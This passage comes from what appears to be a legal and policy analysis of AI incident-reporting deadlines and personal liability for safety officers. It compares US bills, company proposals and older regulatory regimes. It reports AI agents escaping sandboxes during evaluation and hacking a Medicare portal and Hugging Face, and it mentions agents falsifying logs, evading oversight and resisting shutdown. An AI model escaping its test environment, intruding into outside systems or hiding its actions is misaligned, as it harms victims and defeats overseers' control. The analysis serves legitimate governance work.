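In the U.S. House of Representatives, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a longer deadline for a much wider range of events. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (text dated 23 June 2026) would give a developer seven days to report an incident from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one has happened. The Department of Commerce would decide which developers and models the law covers, and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing danger.

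Moran's bill covers model behaviour as well as harm. Reportable behaviour includes trying to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators, resist shutdown or access systems without authorization. Some capabilities are also reportable, such as the ability to help with serious cyberattacks.

This would probably have covered the sandbox escapes that OpenAI saw in late May 2026. A report would have been due by early June, more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it. That argument is plausible for a model that hacks its assigned target in a hacking test, but much less so for one that breaks out of the test.

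The bill also covers near misses, where harm was reasonably likely and only luck or an outsider prevented it. Events stopped by the developer's own safeguards do not count as near misses. This exclusion reduces the number of reports, but a regulator might want to know how often only the last safeguard prevented harm.

The bill could still produce a flood of reports. A model in training may try to get around a restriction many times a day, and the bill, read literally, would require a report of each attempt. Commerce would have to write rules that minimize unnecessary reports, and the bill's usefulness would depend heavily on how well those rules worked.

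In return for reporting, developers get a strong safe harbour. Nobody can use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the developer that submitted it. Governments cannot use the information to regulate or penalize that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. They can still act to contain a danger, or bring a case based on evidence they obtained independently.

The safe harbour protects only the developer. If Congress later made safety officers personally liable, a prosecutor could perhaps use an officer's report against the officer, though not against the company. An officer who understood this would want to consult a lawyer before sending a report. A law that combined Moran's deadline with personal liability would need to extend the protection to whoever signs the report.

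Reports under Moran's bill must state when the developer discovered the problem, so the Commerce Department could tell whether the reports were late. The maximum fine is $2 million a day, and only the developer pays it. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote. In November, Moran became one of three co-chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, so he is well placed to bring it back.

### Anthropic's two proposals

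Anthropic's 2025 proposal named an officer but set no deadline for reporting incidents. Its 2026 proposal gives outside evaluators a deadline.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require each covered company to write a safety framework and identify in it "a primarily responsible corporate officer" for compliance and implementation. It sets no penalty specific to that officer. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, presumably from the company. The company would have to certify that it complies with the framework, but the proposal does not require the officer to sign the certification.

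The company would also have a right to cure, meaning 30 days to correct a violation before being penalized. That makes sense for a missing paragraph in a published document, but it would defeat a reporting deadline, because a developer could report weeks late and claim to have cured the violation. OpenAI said nothing about the Medicare breach for 29 days, which would have been within the cure period.

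In October 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Under the draft, developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk". The law firm's summary does not mention a deadline for the developers' reports or a responsible officer.

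The evaluators' deadline would not have helped with the breaches of 2026. The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, and evaluators' reports seem meant to warn of dangers on that scale. Evaluators can also report only what they see, so in the invented case someone would have had to show them the engineer's email.

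Anthropic's draft also gives the government less power than FRONTIER does. The Secretary of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before stopping a model. Requiring a judge's approval offers some protection against political misuse, but Anthropic would also benefit from the delay.

| Proposal | Who reports | What starts the period | Deadline | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
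| FRONTIER Act | Developer | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Monday 8 March, if the escape counts as loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act | Verification organization | Determining that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours | Probably no report |
| Moran's bill | Developer | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days | Friday 12 March |
| Anthropic's 2026 draft | Outside evaluator | Not specified in Baker Botts' summary | 72 hours | Probably no report |

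### Bills that could put people in prison

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the harshest of the bills in September 2026. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

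The summary does not state how blameworthy a person must be. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison sentences apply to reckless violations by "certain company decisionmakers" and by individuals outside companies. Recklessness is easier to prove than the wilfulness that FRONTIER requires, and the maximum sentence is twice as long as FRONTIER's.

A chief executive who approved a forbidden training run would clearly be at risk of personal liability. A safety officer with the power to approve or block the run might be too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train and release models, looks more like a decision-maker than a member of OpenAI's advisory group does. The risk of liability could make companies reluctant to give safety officers a veto.

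The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem for a criminal law. The definition covers a system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reasonable people already disagree about whether existing models qualify. Defendants would argue that the law did not give them fair warning of what was illegal, and requiring recklessness only partly answers that argument.

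Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would cover more junior staff. Crowell & Moring, relying on news reports, say it would impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards. An engineer who disabled a test network's isolation could be prosecuted, even if a manager had ordered it. It is unclear whether an honest mistake would be a crime. The bill would also make it a "crime against humanity" to deploy a model that destroys a civilian population.

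The Hawley–Murphy bill is harder to classify. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability on the operators and developers of AI agents involved in hacking. An operator can be an individual, but a developer is normally a company, which cannot be imprisoned. Murphy's promise of prison for the heads of AI companies therefore depends either on wording in the bill that names them or on the ordinary rule that people who take part in a company's crime can also be charged.

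In either case, the offence concerns the hacking and the missing safeguards. The safety officer in the invented case did nothing wrong until four days after the break-in, so prosecutors would have to look at what the officer had done about safeguards before 1 March. The officer's later silence would matter mainly as evidence of attitude.

| Proposal | Who is exposed | For what | Level of fault | Maximum | Stage |
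|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 framework | Nobody personally, though it names an officer | | | | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Anyone who breaks an emergency order or directs others to | Defying the order | Wilful | 10 years | In House committee |
| Sanders–Casar | Certain decision-makers, and individuals outside companies | Violating the ban or the pause | Reckless | 20 years | In committee |
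| Khanna | Employees of AI companies | Deploying unauthorized systems or disabling safeguards | Not specified | Not specified | Planned |
| Hawley–Murphy | Operators and developers of agents | Hacking by their agents | Reckless damage by operators; developers who "had reason to know" | Prison, according to Murphy | Introduced |

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. As Tsetis summarizes it, they committed to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, which means no court will enforce it.

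The first commitment adds little for companies that already publish safety frameworks. The audits could add more, because no American law requires developers to hire an outside auditor for their safety work until Illinois's requirement takes effect in 2028. Board oversight would bring safety problems to the directors, but Tsetis's summary includes no duty for them to report those problems to a regulator, and no 72-hour deadline.

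Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who joined the Trump administration in 2025, has claimed that the accord's outside audits expose directors to personal liability. The accord is a voluntary promise to the president, so nobody can sue a director for breaking it. But an audit can give directors warnings, and directors who consciously ignore warnings are liable under Delaware's duty of oversight.

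If an auditor tells the board that agents can get out of the test network, the directors do nothing, and an agent then causes the company a large loss, shareholders could ask to inspect the auditor's report in the board's papers. The report could help them prove what the directors knew, which is usually difficult. Kupor is right about directors who ignore such a report.

Audits do not put directors in general at risk, so he is wrong if that is what he means. A director who reads the report and orders repairs is safer than one who never had an audit, because the audit shows that the company had a working system for finding problems. The claim also does not cover a safety officer who keeps an incident from both the auditor and the board, although shareholders could try to sue that officer separately.

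Executives could also be liable for what they say about the audits. If a listed company told investors that it had met its commitments under the accord, and an executive knew that the auditor had found otherwise, the executive could face a fraud claim like the one against Tim Brown of SolarWinds.

### The case for making executives liable

Tsetis thinks that voluntary commitments are not enough. He argues that companies treat fines as an expense, and that AI leaders can personally make billions from a risky decision while others bear the danger. He also notes that an executive can already be held personally responsible for misstating revenue to investors, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

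The first point is a good argument for penalizing founders and chief executives with large shareholdings, but it hardly applies to a salaried compliance manager, who gains little when a model is released early. A law based on Tsetis's reasoning would apply first to the chief executive and perhaps not to the safety officer at all.

His own experience also fits his proposal less well than he suggests. He says personal responsibility kept him awake when he ran a supplement company. American law treats supplements as a kind of food, and under food law executives can be convicted without knowing that anything was wrong. His proposal for AI stops short of strict liability, so it is much milder than the rule he credits with making him careful, and it might not worry an executive who did not know about a danger.

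In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes holding companies strictly liable for harm caused by AI systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Executives and board members would be personally liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. The stricter standard would fall on the company, which can insure itself and pay damages.

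Neither man's proposal sets a reporting deadline. Tsetis wants to punish leaders who hide problems from regulators, but without a deadline it is hard to tell whether an executive is still investigating a problem or hiding it.

### Objections

Industry critics of the federal proposals have mostly focused on issues other than personal liability. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports complaints that the June draft of the Great American AI Act had an aggressive auditing regime and required developers to share too much data. The draft would fine companies, so critics had less reason to discuss personal liability than in the debate over California's SB 1047.

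The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would reduce liability instead. A frontier developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill was introduced in February and is separate from the reporting law Illinois has since enacted. Sanders and Casar would presumably oppose it, but their own bill also requires at least recklessness. Both sides seem to accept that carelessness alone should not make a developer liable for critical harms or send an executive to prison.

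Legal scholars object more generally that the state gains little by punishing individuals if their company has to pay for all the harm it causes. The company then already has good reason to train, supervise and dismiss staff, and it can judge their conduct better than a court can. Further punishment by the state may also make staff too cautious.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents, where the company can afford the damages, but much weaker for frontier AI. No developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, and the fines for failing to report are small next to the revenue of the largest companies. It is also unclear who inside a company would discipline its chief executive or a co-founder.

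The objection is stronger against penalties for late reports, because Congress could raise the company's fine for those. At FRONTIER's $1 million a day, a month's delay costs a large developer very little. At $50 million a day, the company would probably make sure that somebody read the engineer's email. But a fine that size would also make admitting to a late report more expensive, so a developer that had already missed the deadline might say nothing.

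### No proposal combines all three

None of these proposals combines a named safety officer, personal liability for that officer and a reporting deadline. FRONTIER comes closest. It sets a 72-hour deadline, requires auditors to check that senior people are responsible for safety, and sets prison penalties for individuals. But these are three separate provisions, and an officer who knowingly missed the deadline would not personally violate any of them.

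The next Congress may be more interested. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, although Trump can still veto bills. One of the new members is Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to certify compliance each year. The agenda Crowell & Moring attribute to him includes federal safety standards, fines and whistleblower protections, but not a requirement that an officer certify compliance.

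## What the regimes have in common and where they differ

Most of the regimes from the earlier sections fit into one table. A blank cell means that the question does not arise.

| Regime | Who is liable | For what | Fault needed | Period starts | First report due | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Not reporting | None | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | Confidentiality, but no safe harbour |
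| New York and Illinois AI laws (from 2027) | Developer | Not reporting | None stated | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | In Illinois, employees are protected from retaliation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | Not reporting | Negligence or intent | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days | A report is not an admission |
| British money-laundering law | Nominated officer | Not passing on a suspicion | Close to negligence | Receiving an internal warning | As soon as practicable | From customers' lawsuits, for good-faith consent requests |
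| US bank reporting | Bank, and individuals who act wilfully | Not reporting, or weak controls | Wilfulness, for individuals | Detecting suspicious facts | 30 days | From customers' lawsuits |
| British senior managers regime | Senior manager | Not preventing a breach, or not disclosing a problem | Close to negligence | | No fixed deadline | None specific |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and finance chief | False certificate | Knowledge, for prison | Each financial report | With the financial report | |
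| Delaware's duty of oversight | Directors and officers | Ignoring warning signs | Bad faith | | | |
| US obstruction law (the Uber case) | Anyone | Hiding a breach from a federal inquiry | Corrupt intent | | | |
| EU breach notification (GDPR, NIS2) | Company, and under NIS2 top managers | Not reporting, or weak security | Varies | Becoming aware | 72 hours, or 24 under NIS2 | Under NIS2, notifying does not itself add liability |
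| US critical-infrastructure rule (not yet in force) | Company | Not reporting | None stated | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | Strong safe harbour |
| Nuclear supply (Part 21) | Director or responsible officer | Not notifying | Knowing and conscious | Receiving the information | 2 days, after up to 60 days' evaluation | No safe harbour |
| US consumer products | Company, directors and officers | Not reporting | Close to negligence for fines, wilfulness for prison | Information that supports finding a defect | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days' investigation | No immunity |
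| US food and drugs | Executive with power to prevent the violation | The violation itself | None | | | |
| EU aviation | Staff and employers | Not reporting | Varies | Becoming aware | 72 hours | No penalty for most inadvertent violations |
| US aviation | Nobody, because reporting is voluntary | | | The event | 10 days | Waiver of fine or suspension |

### Punishing silence or punishing the outcome

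A law can penalize an officer for a bad outcome or for failing to report it. American food and drug law punishes executives for food contamination that they had the power to prevent. American nuclear law punishes officers who knowingly fail to tell the regulator about a defective valve, regardless of who caused the defect.

An officer who reports a break-in on time is safe if the law punishes only failure to report, but if the law holds the officer liable for the break-in itself, the report is evidence for the prosecution. British senior managers face both kinds of liability, while European aviation law requires people to report mistakes but drops most penalties for making them.

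Laws that can send individuals to prison for not reporting either give them time to investigate or set no fixed deadline. Deadlines of 24 or 72 hours from first awareness apply mainly to companies, or to aviation staff, whom the law protects once they report. An AI law that could imprison a safety officer for not reporting within 72 hours of first suspicion would have no close precedent among these regimes.

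### When a personal penalty adds to a company's fine

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that it can be useful for the state to punish employees even when their company already pays for all the harm they cause, because the company's harshest punishment may be too mild. The company can dismiss employees and sue them, but they may find other jobs or hide their assets. The state can collect more because it can jail people who do not pay.

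In one example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care reduces the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. But the company can only withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000 after an accident. Care reduces the chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care.

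Suppose the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. Taking care is then worth about $4,000 to the employee, so the employee does it. The company has to pay higher wages to cover the effort and the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. A company can therefore be better off when the state fines its employees.

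A safety officer's savings are tiny compared with the harm a frontier model could cause, so the argument seems to apply to AI companies. It applies less well to founders. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even chief executives had more than a few million dollars, except perhaps at very large companies, but the founders of AI companies may own shares worth billions. A company could threaten to cancel some of those shares, though its board might be unwilling to do so.

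The model also assumes that the company pays for the full harm. In California a developer that fails to report pays at most $1 million, so it has little reason to discipline an officer who ignored the email of 5 March. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning implies that legislators should first raise the company's penalty, then penalize officers where the company's discipline is too weak.

They recommend strict liability for the company and negligence for the employee. An employee who takes the required care is then not liable, which is a strong incentive to take it. In theory, the threat of prison can also work without anyone having to serve a sentence. But courts make mistakes, and an employee who fears one may take too much care or avoid useful work. Defensive reporting by banks looks like an example.

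### Why a company may prefer not to look

A larger fine can also make a company search less for its own violations. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) named this problem, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) illustrates it with an example about employees who deliberately break the law.

If five employees commit offences without monitoring, and the government detects each offence with probability 1/5, the company should expect one fine. If monitoring deters two of the five but produces records that the government can use as evidence, raising the probability of detection to 1/2, the company should expect one and a half fines for the remaining three offences. At $10 million per fine, monitoring raises the expected fines from $10 million to $15 million, before the cost of the monitoring itself, and doubling the fine would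 double that $5 million increase.

A developer whose AI agent breaks into a system faces a similar calculation to an employer whose employee commits a crime. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed old training runs. A developer that expected the full fine for every breach it found would have good reason not to start such an expensive review. Hamdani and Klement make a related point about professional firms, showing that harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage monitoring.

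Arlen and Kraakman propose setting a high penalty and reducing it for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that did all three would still pay something, so that it bore the cost of the harm. A duty backed by this kind of penalty also makes a company's internal warnings more believable. Engineers may doubt that their employer would report an embarrassing break-in, but they have less reason to if silence would cost the company far more than reporting.

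### An unreported break-in

Suppose an AI agent has broken into another company's server, and only the developer knows. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the regulator will discover the break-in and impose a $10 million fine. Silence therefore costs $2 million on average, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty after a report is less than that.

| Rule | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper for the developer |
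|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million fine, reported or not | $2 million | $10 million | Silence |
| $10 million if silent, $1 million after a report | $2 million | $1 million | Reporting |
| $50 million if silent, $10 million after a report | $10 million | $10 million | Neither |

Legislators can therefore reduce the penalty for developers that report, increase it for those that don't, or do both. Relying on heavy fines alone gets harder as the chance of discovery falls. If that chance is 2%, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed $500 million before a developer preferred to report and pay $10 million.

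Reporting also loses a developer customers and harms its reputation. If that damage is worth $3 million whenever the break-in becomes known, a complete safe harbour is not enough to make reporting cheaper than silence. Reporting would cost $3 million, while silence would have an expected cost of $2.6 million, made up of the expected fine and a 20% chance of the same damage. The fine for silence would have to exceed $12 million to make reporting cheaper. Keeping reports confidential would help only if the victim and the press did not find out anyway.

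### Adding the officer's penalty

Suppose the law also fines the safety officer $200,000 if the regulator discovers a break-in that the officer did not report. The officer's expected fine for staying silent is $40,000. But the developer will dismiss an officer who reports, which would cost the officer $300,000 in lost earnings.

| Arrangement | Officer's expected cost of silence | Officer's expected cost of reporting |
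|---|---|---|
| $200,000 fine, which the officer pays | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 fine, which the developer pays | $0 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 fine, with job protection that cuts the risk of dismissal to 10% | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Professional ban that would cost $3 million in earnings | $600,000 | $300,000 |

The fine alone does not change the officer's decision. It would have to exceed $1.5 million to do so, more than many officers could pay. A ban does change the decision, and so does a modest fine combined with effective protection from dismissal.

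Even a ban may fail if the developer has enough at stake. If the fine is $10 million with or without a report, a developer that stays silent saves $8 million on average. It could offer the officer an extra $400,000 to stay quiet and still save $7.6 million. If the fine after a report is only $1 million, the developer would rather report and has no reason to pay for silence. The personal penalty is then useful mainly against officers who want to hide their own mistakes from the developer.

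Prison is different because the developer cannot serve the sentence for the officer. But the developer could still pay someone to accept the risk, particularly if prosecutions were rare.

### If the developer pays the fine

If the developer indemnifies the officer, it takes on the officer's expected fine of $40,000. This raises the developer's expected cost of staying silent from $2 million to $2.04 million, so the personal penalty amounts to a 2% increase in the company's expected fine.

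Britain's financial regulator bans indemnification for fines, but Mullin and Snyder (2005), in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*, found that banning indemnification is usually inefficient. In their model, the company gains from the offence and pays the employee to commit it, which is close to the case of a developer that wants its safety officer to stay silent. Because authorities sometimes punish innocent people, employees at honest companies demand higher pay to bear that risk themselves, and in the model a ban burdens honest companies proportionately more than criminal ones.

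They found one good reason to ban companies from paying their employees' fines. Prosecutors can offer to reduce an employee's fine in return for evidence against the company, but the offer is worthless if the company would have paid the fine anyway. This may matter a lot for AI, because after a break-in that only the developer knows about, the regulator mainly needs information, which the safety officer has. A law could ban the developer from paying the officer's fine and cancel the fine if the officer reported independently. The developer should still be able to pay for the officer's lawyer, since an honest officer may need one too.

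Delaware law gives companies broad power to indemnify officers, so an American law would have to ban indemnification explicitly. That ban could be hard to enforce, because a company can raise an officer's salary instead.

### The officer may not control releases

At OpenAI, executives can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so punishing the group's members for a dangerous release would often punish the wrong people.

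Punishing failure to report largely avoids this problem. A safety officer needs information and a way to contact the regulator to report a break-in, but does not need the power to veto releases. However, AI companies may not let the officer control reports either, and it is unclear who at OpenAI decided when to send the Medicare email.

In a British bank, the nominated officer decides whether to report. An AI law could similarly let the safety officer file a report without anyone's approval, and it could penalize executives who obstruct the report. OpenAI would first have to name such an officer.

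### Nobody has settled what reasonable steps are

Developers and regulators do not agree on how many tests an agent needs before it gets access to hacking tools, or on what monitoring would detect agents that falsify their logs. A regulator that fined an officer for misjudging either question would be setting the standard after the officer had acted.

But an officer can take some steps that do not depend on unsettled science, such as forwarding alerts, making sure that staff preserve logs and asking for proof that a test network is isolated. The British regulator's criticisms of Carlos Abarca after TSB's failed migration were about practical steps like these.

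Arlen and Kraakman accept that vague duties produce inefficient monitoring even if courts decide correctly on average, but they think a poorly specified duty is generally better than strict liability, which may produce no monitoring at all. Polinsky and Shavell warn that mistaken verdicts make employees overcautious. The sensible compromise is therefore to limit personal liability to plain failures and leave difficult technical judgements to the company.

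A law can specify much more precisely what companies must report. Some American states exempted stolen data from breach notification if it was encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. An AI law with an exception for behaviour during tests could create a similar loophole.

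### Good candidates may refuse the post

Security chiefs say in surveys that personal liability makes their job less attractive, and some British financial firms say it deters foreign candidates. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, employers compensate for this risk with higher pay. The employee in their example needs only $1,000 more to accept a small chance of a $100,000 fine.

AI companies can afford such sums, but the example assumes people don't mind risk. Someone who does will want far more than the expected value of the fine, and may refuse to risk prison at any salary. Candidates who expect executives to ignore them are particularly likely to refuse, and a regulator would probably want to hear from those people.

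A law that punished officers only for knowingly failing to report would be easier to accept. A conscientious officer could avoid liability by sending a report, without having to predict what a court would consider reasonable. Such a law would deter fewer candidates than liability for every break-in, but it would not punish careless officers.

### A report may incriminate the person who writes it

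The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from forcing people to testify against themselves in a criminal case. A safety officer who must report a break-in might have to describe their own part in it.

Companies do not have the right against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the right is personal and that a corporation owes its existence to the state, which may therefore investigate how the corporation uses its powers. Officers cannot use their own right to withhold company records either, as Arlen and Kraakman point out. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the court applied this rule to a man who was the sole shareholder of his companies, because he held the records on their behalf. But it added that prosecutors could not use as evidence against him the fact that he had personally handed over the records.

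The safety officer therefore probably could not withhold the engineer's email from a subpoena served on the developer. A new report is different because someone has to write it. If the duty to report belongs to the developer, the developer can choose someone who did nothing wrong to sign the report. A duty that falls on the officer personally, as in nuclear supply, is easier to challenge.

In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a law that required drivers in accidents to stop and give their names. It did so partly because the law applied to drivers in general and not to a group suspected of crime. A duty to report AI incidents looks similar, although a report reveals much more than a name.

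The problem is smaller if the law punishes only the failure to report on time, because an officer who meets the deadline has no offence to confess. But if an officer is already late, a truthful report that gives the date of discovery would prove the offence. Legislators could solve this by barring prosecutors from using the report against the person who signs it, while still letting them use evidence from other sources.

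### Three designs applied to the 2026 breaches

Reports on the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches would have been due on very different dates under different possible rules. One rule requires a report within 72 hours of first suspicion, much like Illinois's law. Another allows 15 days from confirmation, as California's law does if "discovering" means confirming.

The last follows the timetable of the EU's network security directive, requiring an early warning 24 hours after first suspicion, a fuller report at 72 hours and a final one a month later. It adds a safe harbour that bars the regulator from using a timely report to penalize the company or the person who signs it. The protection does not cover lies or deliberate violations.

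We assume for this comparison that each law covers both breaches. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so it must have suspected a breach by then. It detected suspicious activity linked to Hugging Face on 19 July and concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

| Report | Medicare: due | What OpenAI could have known | Hugging Face: due | What OpenAI could have known |
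|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from suspicion | By 15 August | Which portal the agent entered, when, and probably how | 22 July | Its agents were probably responsible |
| 15 days from confirmation | 27 August, or as late as 25 September | Most of what the agent had read | 4 August | More about the agents' route |
| Staged: early warning | By 13 August | That an agent had entered the portal | 20 July | Its agents were probably responsible |
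| Staged: fuller report | By 15 August | Probably how the agent got in | 22 July | First estimate of the damage |
| Staged: final report | By 15 September | Whether the agent took credentials, if the analysis was right | 22 August | Most of what OpenAI published on 26 August |

The choice makes the most difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI's email of 10 September would have been 26 days late under the 72-hour rule. Under the 15-day rule, it would have been 14 days late if documenting the breach counted as confirming it. If OpenAI had argued that it confirmed the breach only when it sent the email, its report would have been due on 25 September, the day after the prime minister told the public about it.

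Little in the email needed a month's work. In the text that Information Age quotes, OpenAI explained that the portal's public query page would pass commands to the server without a login. That explanation and the portal's name would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the weakness. Even the early warning of 13 August would have been enough if it had named the portal.

Hugging Face would have gained less, because OpenAI told it on 20 July, the day the early warning was due and before the other deadlines. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also claimed responsibility publicly on 21 July. The delay that mattered came earlier. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after others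 had contained it and alerted the FBI. None of the three designs would have started the reporting period before OpenAI suspected anything.

Like those in the EU rules and the FRONTIER Act, the deadlines would help a victim only if the company or the regulator also had to warn the victim.

The designs also give a safety officer different incentives. Under the 72-hour rule, an officer who could go to prison would probably report every odd log entry. The 15-day rule gives the officer a reason to avoid confirming anything. Under staged notice, an early report takes little work and carries little legal risk, so a personal penalty for knowingly staying silent would be easier to justify.

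Under staged notice, a developer that misses a deadline may decide to say nothing if it would lose the whole safe harbour by reporting late. If the fine for silence is $10 million and the chance of discovery is 0.2, the expected fine is $2 million, so the penalty for a late report would have to be lower than that for reporting to be the better choice. A fine that grew each day would eventually exceed $2 million unless the law capped it.

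The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that deadlines lead to unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the root cause. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The risk of unreliable reports is a good argument against requiring a complete report within 72 hours, but not against requiring an early warning.

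OpenAI already has a loose version of staged notice for the public. It puts cases that affect outsiders on its "Slow Track", where it intends to publish "an initial notice as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. This wording sets no number of days, so OpenAI decides how soon to publish. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September with six incident reports, which apparently did not include the Medicare breach.

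### GovAI's recommendations on near misses and safe harbours

If a law with a 72-hour deadline had covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May sandbox escapes by 3 June at the latest, more than five weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune, OpenAI has since admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A regulator would still have had to read the report and ask why the evaluation was continuing.

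In its brief of 18 September 2026, GovAI recommends making near-miss reports mandatory and covering models in training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes are necessary to cover the escapes of late May, which harmed no outsider and happened during an internal evaluation. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they did so.

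Before the breaches, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) included near misses among the information that developers could share with governments, other developers and independent experts. It also suggests protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part. For a voluntary scheme, it proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. A developer that stayed silent could then lose its deposit without the regulator having to prove a violation, though somebody would still have to judge good faith.

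The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that a broad duty would make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The volume could be large. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. OpenAI has notified 100 or more organisations of incidents, which at that ratio would correspond to about 30,000 near misses at one company. The comparison with hospitals is crude, but a regulator would need a threshold for reporting, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

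Voluntary reporting also has a mixed record. The American aviation system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those later left. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Aviation also has strong unions, which help run some of its reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.

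GovAI is more cautious about safe harbours than about near misses, and recommends only piloting them. This seems right, because legislators have to decide how far the protection goes before they know how developers will use it. A narrow safe harbour may not persuade a developer's lawyers, while a broad one could let a developer avoid punishment for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

Wei and Heim find broad agreement among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it harmed no one. They also suggest separate systems for learning and for holding companies to account. Safety officers at AI companies could report near misses to a body that cannot fine anyone, as American pilots do to NASA, and report actual break-ins to the regulator. They would then need to know which kind of event had happened. If that was still unclear after 24 hours, they could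 send the same early warning to both.
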